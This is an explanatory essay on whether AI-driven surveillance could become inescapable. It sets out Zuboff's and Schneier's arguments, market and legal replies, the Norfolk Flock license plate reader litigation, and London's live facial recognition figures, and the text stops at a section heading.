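# Could AI surveillance and automated decisions make monitoring impossible to escape?

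## The argument that monitoring could become inescapable, and the main replies

Monitoring is the collection of records about identifiable people, whether or not anyone looks at the records. A supermarket monitors customers through loyalty cards, a phone company monitors subscribers through the towers their phones connect to, and some cities monitor drivers through cameras that read license plates. States monitored people long before computers. In the 1950s and 1960s the FBI tracked alleged communists with wiretaps, informants, intercepted mail and paper index cards, and East Germany relied on a large network of human watchers. Both programs took a lot of labor, because somebody had to follow the suspect, read the letters and file the cards.

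Digital sensors removed most of the labor of collecting records. Machine learning, software that learns patterns from examples, is now doing the same for reading them. Some scholars, engineers and journalists conclude that people may soon be unable to avoid monitoring or the automated decisions based on it. Others answer that the technology makes too many mistakes, that competing firms will offer less intrusive alternatives, or that voters and courts will step in.

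### The argument in five steps

Different writers stress different parts of the argument. Put together, it runs like this:

1. Sensors cover places and activities that people cannot avoid.
2. Machine learning ties the records to particular people at almost no cost in labor.
3. Operators join the records and keep them, so that anyone with access can search the past.
4. Automated decisions (decisions about a person that software makes wholly or mainly by itself) draw on the records where livelihoods are at stake.
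5. Refusing to take part is costly, or looks suspicious.

The five claims rest on separate evidence, and a reader can accept the first three while doubting the rest.

The best-known version of the claim about sensors comes from Shoshana Zuboff, an emeritus professor at Harvard Business School. In the 1980s she compared the computerized workplace to the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which one observer could watch everyone from a single point. By 2015, in *Big other* (Zuboff, 2015), she thought the comparison too mild, because people in a panopticon can stop behaving as the observer wants once they leave the building, but they can't leave commercial data collection. She gave the name Big Other to the network of devices and firms that records everyday experience to make money from it, and wrote that "there is no escape from Big Other." In a later interview, Science Node's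 *Shoshana Zuboff*, she said the sensors are in phones, apps, wearables, household devices, shops and cars.

Zuboff's 2015 account was a forecast, which she drew from two articles by Hal Varian, Google's chief economist. Parts of it have come true. According to *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), a US Supreme Court ruling on police use of phone data, 91% of Americans own a smartphone, and more than 500 million people had switched on Google's Location History service. The service logged a phone's position about every two minutes, to within 20 meters, and could estimate which floor of a building the phone was on.

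A log of positions doesn't show what people say, which a watcher might also want to know. In *AI and Spying*, Bruce Schneier, a security technologist at Harvard, uses the example of a private detective to distinguish surveillance from spying. A detective hired for surveillance reports where the target went, whom they met and what they bought, while one hired to spy plants a bug and reports what the target said. Phones, payment cards and email made surveillance cheap decades ago, but spying stayed expensive because someone had to listen to the recordings and make sense of them. According to Schneier, only this need for human labor kept spying from reaching everybody. Language models, the AI systems that read and write text, remove the need. They can summarize an hour of talk, sort millions of conversations by topic, and identify everyone who mentioned a planned protest.

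In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested how cheaply AI can identify people from what they write online. They found 338 users of the discussion site Hacker News who had linked their accounts to LinkedIn profiles, summarized each person's posts, removed names, handles and links, and gave the summaries to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent named 226 of the 338 correctly and 25 wrongly, and offered no name for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. A skilled investigator would have spotted the same clues given hours for each case, so the agent's advantage was its lower cost. The researchers note that people who publicly link their accounts are easier to find than people who are trying to hide. But the agent also identified 9 of 33 scientists, with 2 wrong guesses, from interview transcripts that Anthropic, an AI developer,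 had partly redacted before release. That result is less certain because the researchers had to check the matches by hand.

Haggerty and Ericson (2000), in *The surveillant assemblage*, were already describing the convergence of once distinct surveillance systems, and thought that Big Brother and the panopticon were poor images for it. A merged and permanent record also makes it possible to search the past. Schneier's examples include finding out where a person was last year, which red sedans used a certain road last month, and who bought every ingredient of a pressure cooker bomb. The people found need not have been suspects at the time. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a related point when he refused to let the US military use his company's models for mass domestic surveillance. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, wrote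 that each purchase, trip or web page may be harmless by itself, but AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life, automatically and for a whole population.

The *Chatrie* case shows how a backward search can work with fairly simple tools. In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. The police had camera footage but did not know his name. About three weeks later they obtained a warrant requiring Google to hand over records of every phone within 150 meters of the building, from half an hour before the robbery to half an hour after. They narrowed the list in stages until Google gave them three names, including that of Okello Chatrie, whom no one had been following. Google received its first warrant of this kind in 2016 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

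The claim about automated decisions is meant to show that records have consequences. Zuboff's examples in the Science Node interview include services that analyze social media profiles and sell landlords judgments on whether someone will be a good tenant, or sell employers judgments on personality. Varian, whom she was criticizing, described with approval a lender that responds to missed car payments by preventing the car from starting and tracking its location. If many employers or lenders buy the same software, a situation researchers call monoculture, the same mistake can follow a person from one to the next.

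The remaining option is to stay out altogether. Schneier argues that there is "no reasonable way for us to opt out" of internet surveillance, because online businesses earn their money from it. The Supreme Court described how Google repeatedly prompted people to turn on Location History and warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" without it. Trying to avoid monitoring can also draw suspicion. One of Schneier's sample searches looks for pairs of phones that move toward each other, switch off, and switch on again an hour later while moving apart. It would pick out people because they took the sensible precaution of switching off their phones. Withholding data can draw suspicion even without police involvement, through what economists call unraveling. People with favorable data disclose it, until not disclosing looks like a sign of unfavorable data.

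### Why "nobody has time to look" no longer reassures

For years, the most comforting reply to fears of inescapable monitoring was that the watchers had more data than they could use. James Ball, a journalist who worked on the *Guardian*'s reporting of Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013, recalls how well the facts supported this reply. The National Security Agency had spent billions of dollars on bulk data collection, but when Congress asked for results, the agency could point only to a single $8,500 donation to the Somali group al-Shabab. London had filled up with cameras, but no one watched most of the footage.

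Ball (2026), in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, argues that both cases were failures of analysis, and that AI has fixed the analysis. He writes that pervasive surveillance is now "a matter of policy and budget priorities alone," meaning that no further invention is necessary. The Argument, an American magazine, published much the same diagnosis in 2026, arguing that data collection had outpaced the ability to interpret the data and that AI closes the gap. Ball's evidence is stronger on what is possible than on what is happening. He describes a central scenario, which he labels hypothetical, in which federal agents use AI personas to infiltrate protest groups and arrive with the members' faces already loaded into recognition systems. He shows that the technologies this would require exist and are widely used, but not that any agency has combined them.

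In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts an interview show about AI, estimated the cost of using AI to process footage from all the surveillance cameras in the United States. He assumed 100 million cameras, one frame from each every ten seconds, 1,000 tokens per frame (tokens are the small units a model breaks its input into) and a price of 10 cents per million tokens. One camera then produces about 3.15 million frames a year, or 3.15 billion tokens, which cost $315 to process. Processing footage from all the cameras costs roughly $30 billion a year. Patel also assumed that the price of a given level of AI ability falls tenfold each year, which would reduce the annual cost to $3 billion after one year and $300 million after two.

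Patel's estimate covers the cost of analyzing camera images but not of obtaining them, and many cameras are privately owned and not on a common network. It also leaves out identifying people, which takes more than a model that can describe an image. Even if the real cost were several times higher, Patel's conclusion would hold, because a few years of falling prices would make up the difference. He thinks the remaining barrier is a shared political expectation that the country does not do this sort of thing.

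### Three replies

The technical reply disputes the claims that software can reliably tie records to people and that automated decisions built on those records work. Machines misread license plates, mismatch faces and draw wrong conclusions from text. When the people a system looks for are rare in the crowd (a low base rate), even an accurate system can produce mostly false alerts. Language models can also be overconfident. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* cites a study in which five models overestimated the chance that their answers were right by between 20% and 60%, along with OpenAI's warning that a 2023 model could be "confidently wrong." Models have improved a great deal since then, so those figures are a poor guide to how future models will perform.

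Another version of this reply criticizes the critics' rhetoric. Hafermalz (2021), reviewing Zuboff's 2019 book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, warned that treating people as helpless before the technology may support the industry's hype about all-powerful algorithms. Rob Lucas, reviewing the same book in New Left Review, argued that prediction has an economic limit. Advertisers cannot guarantee sales to everyone, because consumers have limited money and each guaranteed sale leaves less for others. Firms therefore profit from predicting behavior just accurately enough. This is a good argument against Zuboff's fear of total control, but it does little for someone who wants to be left alone, since even rough predictions require firms to keep records.

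The larger problem with relying on errors to limit surveillance is that a mistake does not free the person it misjudges. Just Security describes automation bias, the habit of treating a computer's output as correct until someone proves otherwise, and adds that analysts may expect more blame for ignoring a true warning than for acting on a false one. A person wrongly flagged may lose an immigration benefit, face extra questioning at the border, or be put on a watchlist that is nearly impossible to challenge. Monitoring can therefore be too inaccurate to help its operator and still be inescapable for the people it misjudges.

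Economists have a different answer to the claims about livelihoods and what people lose by refusing. George Stigler outlined it in *The Law and Economics of Privacy*, a 1980 issue of the *Journal of Legal Studies*. He argued that where transactions are voluntary and firms compete, buyers and sellers will exchange the efficient amount of information, given how much each side values knowledge and privacy, so the state has no reason to interfere. On this view, a firm that tracks less will win over customers who dislike tracking, and those who accept it presumably get something worthwhile in return, such as cheaper insurance for careful drivers. Lenard and Rubin (2010) extended the argument to the internet, writing that firms have an incentive to satisfy their customers' privacy preferences and that the restrictions then proposed would leave consumers worse off. Varian says more bluntly that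 people share private information because they get something in return.

Behavior seems to support the economists. In one experiment almost 90% of participants said they were highly concerned about privacy, and almost 90% agreed to give their name and address for a loyalty card. Cofone, a law professor at Oxford, thinks this evidence has been misread. In *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, he argues that people who disclose because they give in to temptation should value a way to commit themselves in advance, while people who disclose because they cannot tell what will happen to the data should prefer being able to change their minds. He ran an online field experiment that put a price on both options, and participants valued flexibility more. He concludes that people are choosing under uncertainty about what firms collect, whom they share it with and what harm may follow, and he considers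 that uncertainty a market failure. Competition cannot give people the privacy they want if they cannot tell which firm offers it.

Stigler's reasoning also applies only where there is a transaction. Someone who drives past a police camera isn't buying anything and can't switch to a competing provider. Zuboff argues that even private companies in the same industry tend to make money in the same way, which is why airlines and banks differ so little from their competitors. Whether a less intrusive insurer, lender or employer exists is an empirical question, and the answer varies by market.

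The remaining reply is that law and politics can affect whether sensors are installed and whether anyone may combine and search the records. Schneier himself partly takes this view. In Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (2026), he and Jon Penney, who wrote a book on chilling effects, give a dark account of where AI surveillance is heading, but they regard the outcome as a choice. They call for bans on facial recognition, limits on how long anyone may keep data, and the breakup of what they call state and tech cartels.

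Courts have already made some of these choices. In 2018 the US Supreme Court held that police need a warrant to demand a week of a person's phone location records. In *Chatrie*, decided on June 29, 2026, the Court extended the protection to short periods. It ruled that police had carried out a search when they obtained location data from Google, because people reasonably expect such records to stay private. It rejected the government's argument that users had given up their privacy by sharing the data with Google, reasoning that phones are a practical necessity of modern life. The ruling leaves open whether the warrant was valid. Google had already moved Location History from its servers to users' phones in July 2025, and it says it can no longer answer such warrants. Data collection that had reached hundreds of millions of people was therefore reversible, though Google made that decision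 itself.

The protection applies when the government compels a company to hand over records, but US agencies take the position that it does not apply when they buy similar data on the open market. Just Security reports that the military has bought location data from sources including a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. A bill to stop such purchases passed the House of Representatives in 2024, but the Senate never took it up. Suppliers who object are also easy to replace. A few months after Amodei's refusal, the Pentagon announced deals with eight other AI companies.

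Democratic government is also a weaker safeguard than it may seem. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared six AI systems, including American license plate readers, British facial recognition vans and a Chinese police platform in Xinjiang. The researchers found regulatory gaps, ineffective human oversight and the reuse of administrative data for policing under both kinds of government, although they had expected the features that enable authoritarian practices to differ sharply between them. Systems split among many bodies were a particular problem because no one was accountable for the whole. The study shows that elections alone do not prevent these problems, but it cannot show how common they are, because it covers only six systems, chosen partly because enough public documentation existed.

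### Routes out, and what "inescapable" means

A route out is any way that a person or a community can stop the monitoring, or stop its results from affecting them. There are five:

- Evasion means avoiding or defeating a sensor, as when a driver takes a back road that has no plate reader.
- Refusal means declining to give data, or opting out where the operator allows it. A shopper who turns down the loyalty card and pays full price has refused.
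- Switching means moving to a provider, employer or place that monitors less, for example to an insurer that does not ask how its customers drive.
- Contest means challenging a record or a decision before a person, a regulator or a court. A borrower whom a bank's software has turned down might ask an employee to look at the file again.
- Collective removal ends a system for everyone, through a vote, a law or a canceled contract. Residents who persuade their council to take down the cameras have used it.

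The five-step argument affects some of these routes more than others. Dense sensors make evasion harder, and stored records make it harder still, because a person would have to evade the camera before having any reason to. The cost of refusing plainly makes refusal harder. But none of the steps rules out collective removal, so Schneier and Penney can accept nearly all of the argument and still call for bans. Ruling that out requires the stronger claim that monitoring could become permanent by helping a government suppress any opposition that might end it. The Schneier on Security essay makes a milder, related claim. It argues that attitudes to same-sex relationships and marijuana changed because some people were able to live against the rules long enough to persuade others, and that people who expect a camera to report them will be slower to try.

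Writers on this subject often don't distinguish between monitoring that is hard to escape and monitoring that is impossible to escape. Zuboff's "no escape" means that escape is impossible. Schneier's complaint about opting out uses the word "reasonable," which makes it a claim about the burden of escaping and easier to defend. Anyone can leave their phone at home, but a retired person may hardly notice the difference, while a delivery driver who gets work through an app would lose the job. The same system can therefore be escapable for one person and practically inescapable for another.

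Being recorded is also different from being affected by monitoring. Years of unwatched footage in London changed very little for the people in it. But a false match can bring the police to someone they weren't looking for, and people who suspect that a camera is running may censor themselves even if it is broken. Evasion prevents a record from being made, while contesting a decision usually leaves the record in place and tries to undo its consequences. For example, a borrower who wins an appeal gets the loan, but the file remains.

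For these reasons, it is more useful to ask which ways of avoiding a license plate reader, a credit score or a hiring program were open, who could use them, and what they had to give up to do so. Asking only whether monitoring is inescapable is too blunt.

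## License plate readers in American cities

A license plate reader is a camera that photographs passing vehicles and stores the plate, place and time in a searchable database. American police have used these cameras for more than fifteen years. For most of that time, a city might own a few and point them at high-crime streets. Flock Safety, an Atlanta company founded in 2017, rents them out dozens or hundreds at a time and links its customers' databases, so an officer in one town can look up a car that passed through another.

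Individual drivers have few ways to escape license plate readers. They can't opt out, because the law requires them to display a plate, and they can't switch to a competing road. Avoiding the cameras is impractical in a city with many of them, partly because police choose the locations with evasion in mind. Drivers can still contest the monitoring or work together to get the cameras removed, and Americans have been trying both, with mixed results.

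### From photograph to shared search

A Flock camera usually sits on a pole beside the road and photographs about 97% of the cars passing in one direction, day and night. Most of the cars it misses are hidden behind other cars. Software reads the plate, and the system uploads the image to Flock's servers with the time and place. The software also records the car's make, type, color, and features such as a roof rack or bumper stickers, which Flock calls a Vehicle Fingerprint. An officer who has only half a plate number, or only a description, can still search for the car. The software can detect a person in an image, but matching the face would take a separate technology. Most of these details come from Soyfer and Frommer (2026), *Opening Brief of Appellants*. They represent two drivers who sued the city of Norfolk, Virginia, so they argue for one side, but they rely heavily on testimony from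 Flock's own representative.

In the simplest database search, an officer types in a plate and sees every photograph of it from the retention period, which is the number of days a department keeps its images. An officer can also pull up everything one camera recorded during a given hour. Departments load hotlists of plates, such as those of stolen cars, and officers get an alert when a camera reads one.

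Flock also sells software that automates some detective work. Its Convoy Analysis tool finds cars that repeatedly turn up at the same places at about the same times, which may mean the drivers know each other. Another tool predicts which way a car will go after it passes a camera, and the Vehicle Journey Map plots every sighting of a car.

Police departments that use Flock cameras can share their data with other departments, and shops and homeowners' associations that rent the cameras can share theirs with the police. According to *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* (Sanders, 2026), officers in Texas searched 83,000 cameras nationwide in May 2025 for a woman who they said had carried out her own abortion. The search included cameras in Washington and Illinois, where abortion is legal. The sheriff said that her family feared she was bleeding to death and that his officers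 wanted to get her to a hospital. Even if his account is accurate, a county office in Texas could search cameras in states whose voters have no say over that office.

Flock says the network collects more than 20 billion data points a month. It passed 100,000 cameras in June 2026, according to a headline in the news listings of the Institute for Justice, the law firm behind the Norfolk suit. Those figures work out to roughly 6,700 cars per camera per day, or one every 13 seconds.

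### What Norfolk's cameras recorded

Norfolk's police decided in 2022 to rent 20 cameras. By January 2023 they had signed a five-year agreement for 172, at $2,500 per camera per year. According to the ruling in the drivers' case, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026), the city now runs 176 cameras in 75 clusters. They are clustered because a single intersection can have up to four, one for each direction of travel. Most are at busy intersections, in commercial areas, near freeway ramps and on the main roads into and out of the city.

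In four weeks of spring 2025, Norfolk's license plate cameras logged about 41 million passing vehicles. The cameras cost the city about $440,000 a year, or less than a tenth of a cent per vehicle logged. Mark Talbot, the police chief, told the city council that a driver could hardly make a trip of any length without passing a camera. The police can also search 43 cameras in Norfolk that belong to others, including the public housing authority, a university, and Home Depot and Lowe's stores.

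The two drivers are Lee Schmidt, a retired Navy veteran who lives in Norfolk, and Crystal Arrington, a healthcare worker from neighboring Portsmouth who often drives clients to appointments in the city. Norfolk had to hand over what its system had recorded about them between February 19 and early July 2025.

| | Schmidt | Arrington |
|---|---|---|
| Sightings by Norfolk's own cameras | 475 | 325 |
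| The same, per day | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| Sightings by all Flock cameras in the region | 526 | 849 |
| The same, per day | 3.9 | 6.3 |
| Average distance between sightings in Norfolk | 3.5 miles | 2.5 miles |
| Average time between sightings in Norfolk | 47.5 minutes | 49.5 minutes |

The judge used slightly lower daily figures, between two and three, from the city's expert, who dropped repeat photographs taken by the same camera within a minute of each other. Both drivers were among the 5% of vehicles that the system recorded most often, so it has fewer photographs of most cars.

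The last two rows of the table cover only days with more than one sighting. A car in city traffic might need ten minutes to drive 3.5 miles, so for most of a 47-minute gap, Schmidt's car was parked or on streets without cameras. The data can't show which, or where he was. But these are averages, and some days had many more sightings. Norfolk's cameras photographed Arrington's car 14 times on one day, and an expert for the drivers used those sightings to work out when she visited her father and for how long.

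### Why the judge found no search

The drivers argued that the program violates the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches. Courts consider it a search when the government intrudes on something people reasonably expect to keep private, and police generally need a warrant to do so. If recording cars on public streets is not a search, the Fourth Amendment does not restrict it.

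In 1983 the Supreme Court held that a driver on public roads has no reasonable expectation of privacy in moving from one place to another, because anyone could watch. In 2012 it ruled against police who had tracked a suspect's car with a GPS device for 28 days. The majority did so because officers had physically attached the device to the car, but five justices thought that tracking someone for that long was a problem in itself.

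Their view prevailed in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police investigating a string of robberies had obtained records of the cell towers that Carpenter's phone had connected to, without a warrant. The records held 12,898 location points over roughly four months, an average of 101 a day. Each point located the phone only to within an area of one-eighth of a square mile to four square miles. The Court still held that obtaining the records was a search, because people reasonably expect privacy in "the whole of their physical movements." It considered how much the records revealed about a person's life and how cheaply police could get them. It was also troubled that police could look back at anyone's past movements, even if they had not suspected that person at the time.

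Three years later the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia, applied *Carpenter* to aerial surveillance in Baltimore. Planes had photographed about 90% of the city for around twelve hours a day. People showed up only as blurred dots, but police could follow a dot and then work out who it was. The court held that using the images without a warrant was probably unconstitutional.

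Judge Mark Davis ruled for the city in the Norfolk case on January 27, 2026. He accepted that the two drivers could challenge the collection of their data, since the cameras were photographing them constantly. They could not challenge searches of the database, because no officer had looked up either of them outside the lawsuit. Davis considered what the database could reveal if someone did search it, rather than ruling only that photographs nobody looks at reveal nothing about where a person went. He still found no search under the Fourth Amendment.

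His main reason was the cameras' limited coverage. Norfolk has 66 square miles and about 1,700 miles of road, and the cameras cover 75 spots. Davis compared this to laying a black sheet of paper with 75 holes in it over each of the Baltimore photographs. The system, he wrote, has "many thousands more blind spots than it has unblinking eyes." Carpenter's phone had produced 30 to 50 times as many location points a day as the cameras produced for the two drivers. The phone data also covered his movements indoors, whereas the cameras rarely show where a trip started or ended. On what the public expects, he noted that Virginia's legislature had recently addressed the question. A state law that took effect in July 2025 cut the retention period from 30 days to 21, limited the purposes for which police may search, and barred sharing with agencies outside the state.

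Daily counts are an incomplete comparison because they don't measure precision. A phone record in *Carpenter* could be miles off, while a plate reader places a car at an exact intersection. Davis acknowledged this difference but thought phone tracking was so intrusive because it never stopped.

He also wrote that surveillance by plate reader could become unconstitutional at some point, but that in Norfolk the answer was "not today." He added in a footnote that cameras on one street corner after another might resemble the GPS tracking that had worried five justices in 2012. He declined to say how many sightings a day would be too many, though he said that even five or ten would not amount to an ankle monitor. Arrington's regional average of 6.3 falls inside that range, so counting the neighbors' cameras would probably not have changed his mind. Norfolk's deputy police chief has said that the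 department will consider more cameras as money becomes available, and each one would weaken the argument that won the case.

### Filling the gaps by inference

The drivers respond that police don't need a continuous record. Chad Higdon-Topaz, a professor of applied mathematics, tested this by using transport planning data to generate more than 15,000 typical car trips in Norfolk and comparing them with the camera locations. About 79% of the trips passed at least one camera. By his measure, 55% of the trips were reconstructible, meaning someone could infer part of the route from the first and last sightings.

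People also repeat their trips. If each of a person's six regular trips has a 55% chance of being reconstructible, there is a less than 1% chance that none of them can be reconstructed. Higdon-Topaz calculated a 99.4% probability that at least one of the six could be reconstructed and a 77.9% probability for at least three.

These figures come from a model that assumes ideal operating conditions. They also cover only the part of a trip between the first and last cameras, while the sensitive part is often at the ends. Parking outside a clinic reveals more about a person than crossing a bridge. Higdon-Topaz tried to address this by mapping where a person could have gone during an unusually long gap between camera readings, but choosing among the possible places requires other information.

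Police usually have other information besides plate sightings. A Norfolk officer testified in a state court that he had used Flock data to reconstruct a suspect's route and disprove the suspect's claim to have gone another way. When those sightings aren't enough, officers look up home addresses and check street video. Norfolk's police are installing 65 video cameras of their own in roughly the same areas as the plate readers.

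Davis rejected what he called the jigsaw theory. In Baltimore the planes had recorded people's movements, and police needed other information mainly to identify them. In Norfolk police would need other information to find out where a car had gone. The more such work officers have to do, he reasoned, the less the tracking can be attributed to the cameras. Soyfer and Frommer reply that, under the Supreme Court's decision in *Carpenter*, a search is still a search even if police must draw inferences from the data. Without such inferences, the phone records in that case could not place anyone at a particular address.

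Both sides read the precedents reasonably. But Davis's position depends on it taking a lot of work to draw inferences, and software is taking over that work. Flock already sells tools that link cars to one another and predict routes. Davis considered only the functions Norfolk was using, as a judge has to.

### Oklahoma, Alabama and the appeals

In October 2026 Sara Hill, a federal judge in Oklahoma, reached the opposite result. She found that a deputy had looked up a passing car for no apparent reason except its California plate. The search returned a month of data with more than fifty sightings in several states. Sanders reports that Hill called the practice "indiscriminate mass surveillance" and barred the prosecution from using the results. A month later Bill Lewis, a judge in Alabama, refused to do the same for a man accused of taking a minor across state lines for sex. Lewis found Hill's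 reasoning unpersuasive. In his view, each photograph is a snapshot of a car on a public road, and a judge must rule on the cameras as they are without guessing what Flock may one day be able to do.

Hill and Davis disagreed partly because an officer in Oklahoma had run a search on a person he had no reason to suspect, and got results from a network that crossed state lines. The rest of the disagreement was about the law. Davis and Lewis asked how much of a person's life the cameras capture now, while Hill also considered where the spread of the cameras was heading. The number of sightings can't explain the disagreement. Fifty sightings in a month is fewer than two a day, and fewer than Norfolk's cameras recorded for either driver there. At the rates in the table, a three-week search in Norfolk would have returned about 75 sightings of Schmidt and 50 of Arrington.

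The driver in the Oklahoma case learned about the search because the government prosecuted him, so he could challenge it. People whom police look up but never charge normally don't find out, so they can't challenge the search.

In *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, Tokson (2026) took the recent federal and state cases as a sign that the cameras are unconstitutional. Flock told reporters that Hill's ruling goes against the great weight of authority and that it expects a higher court to overturn it. Flock is right that most rulings so far go against Hill's. Davis cited a survey of case law in which nearly every court to consider the question had found that looking up a plate in such a database is not a search.

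Appeals courts are now considering whether police use of license plate readers is constitutional. The federal appeals court in Chicago has ruled that the cameras do not necessarily amount to unconstitutional tracking (Bilyk, 2026, *IL license plate cameras aren’t unconstitutional surveillance*). Two residents had sued the Illinois State Police, which keeps its data for months, much longer than Norfolk does. In *United States v. Sturdivant*, a federal trial judge in the Northern District of Ohio called the question "close and difficult" before siding with the police, who had searched plate databases while investigating a series of robberies. That case is now before another appeals court, where the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, filed a brief on November 9 (Crocker, 2026, *We’re Asking an Appeals Court to Require a Warrant for ALPR Searches*).

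Schmidt and Arrington appealed to the Fourth Circuit in February 2026, and their lawyers filed their main brief in April. The court does not appear to have ruled yet. It will have to consider *Chatrie*, in which the Supreme Court held in June that obtaining even a short stretch of phone location data is a search. That ruling makes it harder to maintain, as Davis did, that surveillance must capture nearly all of someone's movements to count as a search. The city can still respond that phones, unlike cars, go indoors with their owners. *Chatrie* itself is back before the Fourth Circuit, and a former magistrate judge and a group of law professors want the court to find the warrant in that case too broad, according to Law360's *Ex-Judge, Law Profs Urge 4th Circ. To Limit Digital Warrants*.

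### Solved crimes, errors and misuse

Police departments rent the cameras because they help with investigations. Norfolk's police have used theirs to find stolen cars, missing people and vehicles seen leaving violent crimes. Defenders of plate readers also cite research, and Tokson points to a study suggesting that the cameras can reduce car theft. Car theft is the crime they seem most likely to reduce, since a stolen car's plate goes on a hotlist and the next camera it passes alerts police. For other crimes, Tokson links to a police trade site's collection of seven solved cases. These cases show that detectives use the data, but not how many they would have solved without it. Finding out would require comparing similar places with and without cameras.

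Another argument is that most drivers hardly notice the cameras. Flock Safety says in *Automated License Plate Readers and the Fourth Amendment* (2025) that its cameras take still images at fixed points and do not build a dossier on anyone's movements. Neither Norfolk driver had ever been the subject of a police search. Davis thought that cities and states should be free to try new methods of policing, with the public and its elected representatives setting the limits.

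License plate readers also lead police to innocent people. A city inspector general in Los Angeles found that in two months the police had investigated 161 car owners because Flock had mistakenly flagged their vehicles as stolen. The Institute for Justice (2026) says that camera errors have led police to pull over, jail or hold at gunpoint dozens of innocent motorists. In the Norfolk appeal, a brief written for the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, cites a Colorado case that ended in a $1.9 million settlement (Wasserman, 2026, *Brief of Amici Curiae*).

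Errors like these are hard to avoid at this scale. If only one sighting in a million set off a false alarm, Norfolk's cameras would still produce about 40 a month. Better software will reduce misreadings, but it can't prevent false alarms when the hotlist is wrong.

Some officers search for their own reasons. According to press reports that Soyfer and Frommer cite, a police chief in Kansas used Flock cameras 164 times to track his ex-girlfriend. In Lufkin, Texas, prosecutors indicted an officer on 100 felony charges over misuse of Flock data. As far as anyone knows, such cases are a tiny share of all searches, but records from Norfolk show how misuse could go unnoticed. Officers there have never needed a warrant or a supervisor's approval to search. Until May 2025, no official had looked at the audit files, which by then covered more than 230,000 searches. The most common reasons officers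 had entered were "cj," "stolen" and "inv." One officer had typed "la la la la," and another had repeatedly entered "protestor identification" without anyone asking why.

Virginia's new law requires a case number and an offense for each search. Norfolk's police concede that nobody checks whether the case numbers are real, because there are too many. They also believe the 21-day limit does not apply to data an officer has downloaded.

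### The cancellations

The cameras have met more resistance in city councils than in the courts. *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Secure Justice, a nonprofit that campaigns on digital rights, counted more than 90 cities and counties that ended Flock contracts in August 2026 alone, and more than 200 since 2021. Austin, Cambridge in Massachusetts and Eugene in Oregon had left earlier. Tokson, writing in November, gives a lower figure of more than 80 cities that had canceled or declined to renew, so the totals depend on who is counting and what they include. The movement has crossed party lines.

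In Florida, Governor Ron DeSantis, a Republican, said that where people drive is none of the government's business, and on August 31 the state transportation department barred plate readers from state highways. Several sheriffs then dropped Flock altogether. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott, also a Republican, stopped state agencies from spending public money on Flock cameras. His order came just before the Texas Tribune revealed that one agency had used $30 million from a car insurance tax to pay for a network of them. El Paso and several smaller places then ended their contracts.

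Los Angeles is a less clear case. In July its police department said it would not renew its contract with Flock, but the dispute was over a term that gave the company ownership of the data. The two sides were still negotiating in September. A rule that any new contract for plate readers needs public input and a vote by the civilian police commission may be the more lasting change.

Residents who want the cameras removed first have to find out what the cameras do, which can be difficult even for the police. Falayi (2026) reports in *Inside Virginia’s city halls, concerns, confusion rise with Flock surveillance protests* that when a resident asked how the College of William & Mary shares its Flock data, the college's police chief passed the question to the company. A Flock vice president sent the chief prepared questions and answers to forward, but they did not directly address the resident's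 question. A college spokesperson called the exchange standard.

The 200 cancellations so far amount to about 4% of the more than 5,000 communities that Flock says it serves. Florida's measure covers only state highways and Abbott's order covers only state money, so cities and counties in both states can keep renting cameras. Even strict limits may not hold. Vermont's legislature tried to restrict plate readers, but police there found a way around the law, according to a July 2026 headline listed by the Institute for Justice.

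How much a cancellation reduces the tracking of a particular driver depends on where else that person drives. If Norfolk had taken down all of its cameras at the start of 2025, 475 of the 526 sightings of Schmidt's car would not have been recorded. Arrington would have gained much less, because other Flock cameras, run by neighboring towns, shops and institutions, recorded her car more than 500 times in the same months. Norfolk's council has no power to remove most of those cameras.

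## Live facial recognition in London

People can avoid plate readers by walking or taking the bus, but live facial recognition identifies people on foot. Cameras scan everyone who passes a certain spot, software compares each face with a watchlist of people the police are looking for, and nearby officers can stop anyone who appears to match. Police in China use face recognition on a far larger scale, but London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) publishes figures for every deployment, so outsiders can check its results.

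The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists 295 deployments between January 6 and October 16, or about one a day. The totals are roughly 4.6 million faces scanned, 2,880 alerts and 1,500 arrests. The Met confirmed only 17 of the alerts as mistakes. Many people must have passed the cameras more than once, so the number of people scanned is lower than 4.6 million.

### From a face to an alert

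The software finds a face in the video and turns it into a template, a list of numbers calculated so that two pictures of the same person give similar lists. It then compares the template with a stored one for everyone on the watchlist and gives each pair a similarity score. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, scores run from 0 to 1, and the system discards any below a threshold that police can adjust. Some British police systems use 0.6, and the Met used 0.64 throughout 2026. When a score passes the threshold, the system alerts officers, who decide whether to stop the person.

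If a face matches nobody on the watchlist, the system deletes the face's template immediately and blurs the person's image, according to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) of a ruling on the Met's policy. The Met also deletes the watchlist after each deployment. It cannot use this system to look up where an ordinary passer-by was last week, the way Norfolk's police can look up a car.

Besides live facial recognition, the Metropolitan Police has a retrospective system, which compares faces in security camera footage, phone videos or pictures from the public with part of its database of custody photographs. Even after deleting someone's live scan, the force could therefore still identify them from ordinary camera footage of the same street if it already has their custody photograph.

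The Met describes each watchlist as "bespoke" and draws it up no more than 24 hours before using it. The sizes suggest the lists differ little from place to place. On January 6 the list for Ilford, in east London, had 16,843 entries, and the list for Harrow, on the other side of the city, had 16,834. By October the lists had about 18,500. Similar sizes don't prove that the names were the same, but a list tailored to one high street is unlikely to need 17,000 names.

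### Croydon, the West End and handheld devices

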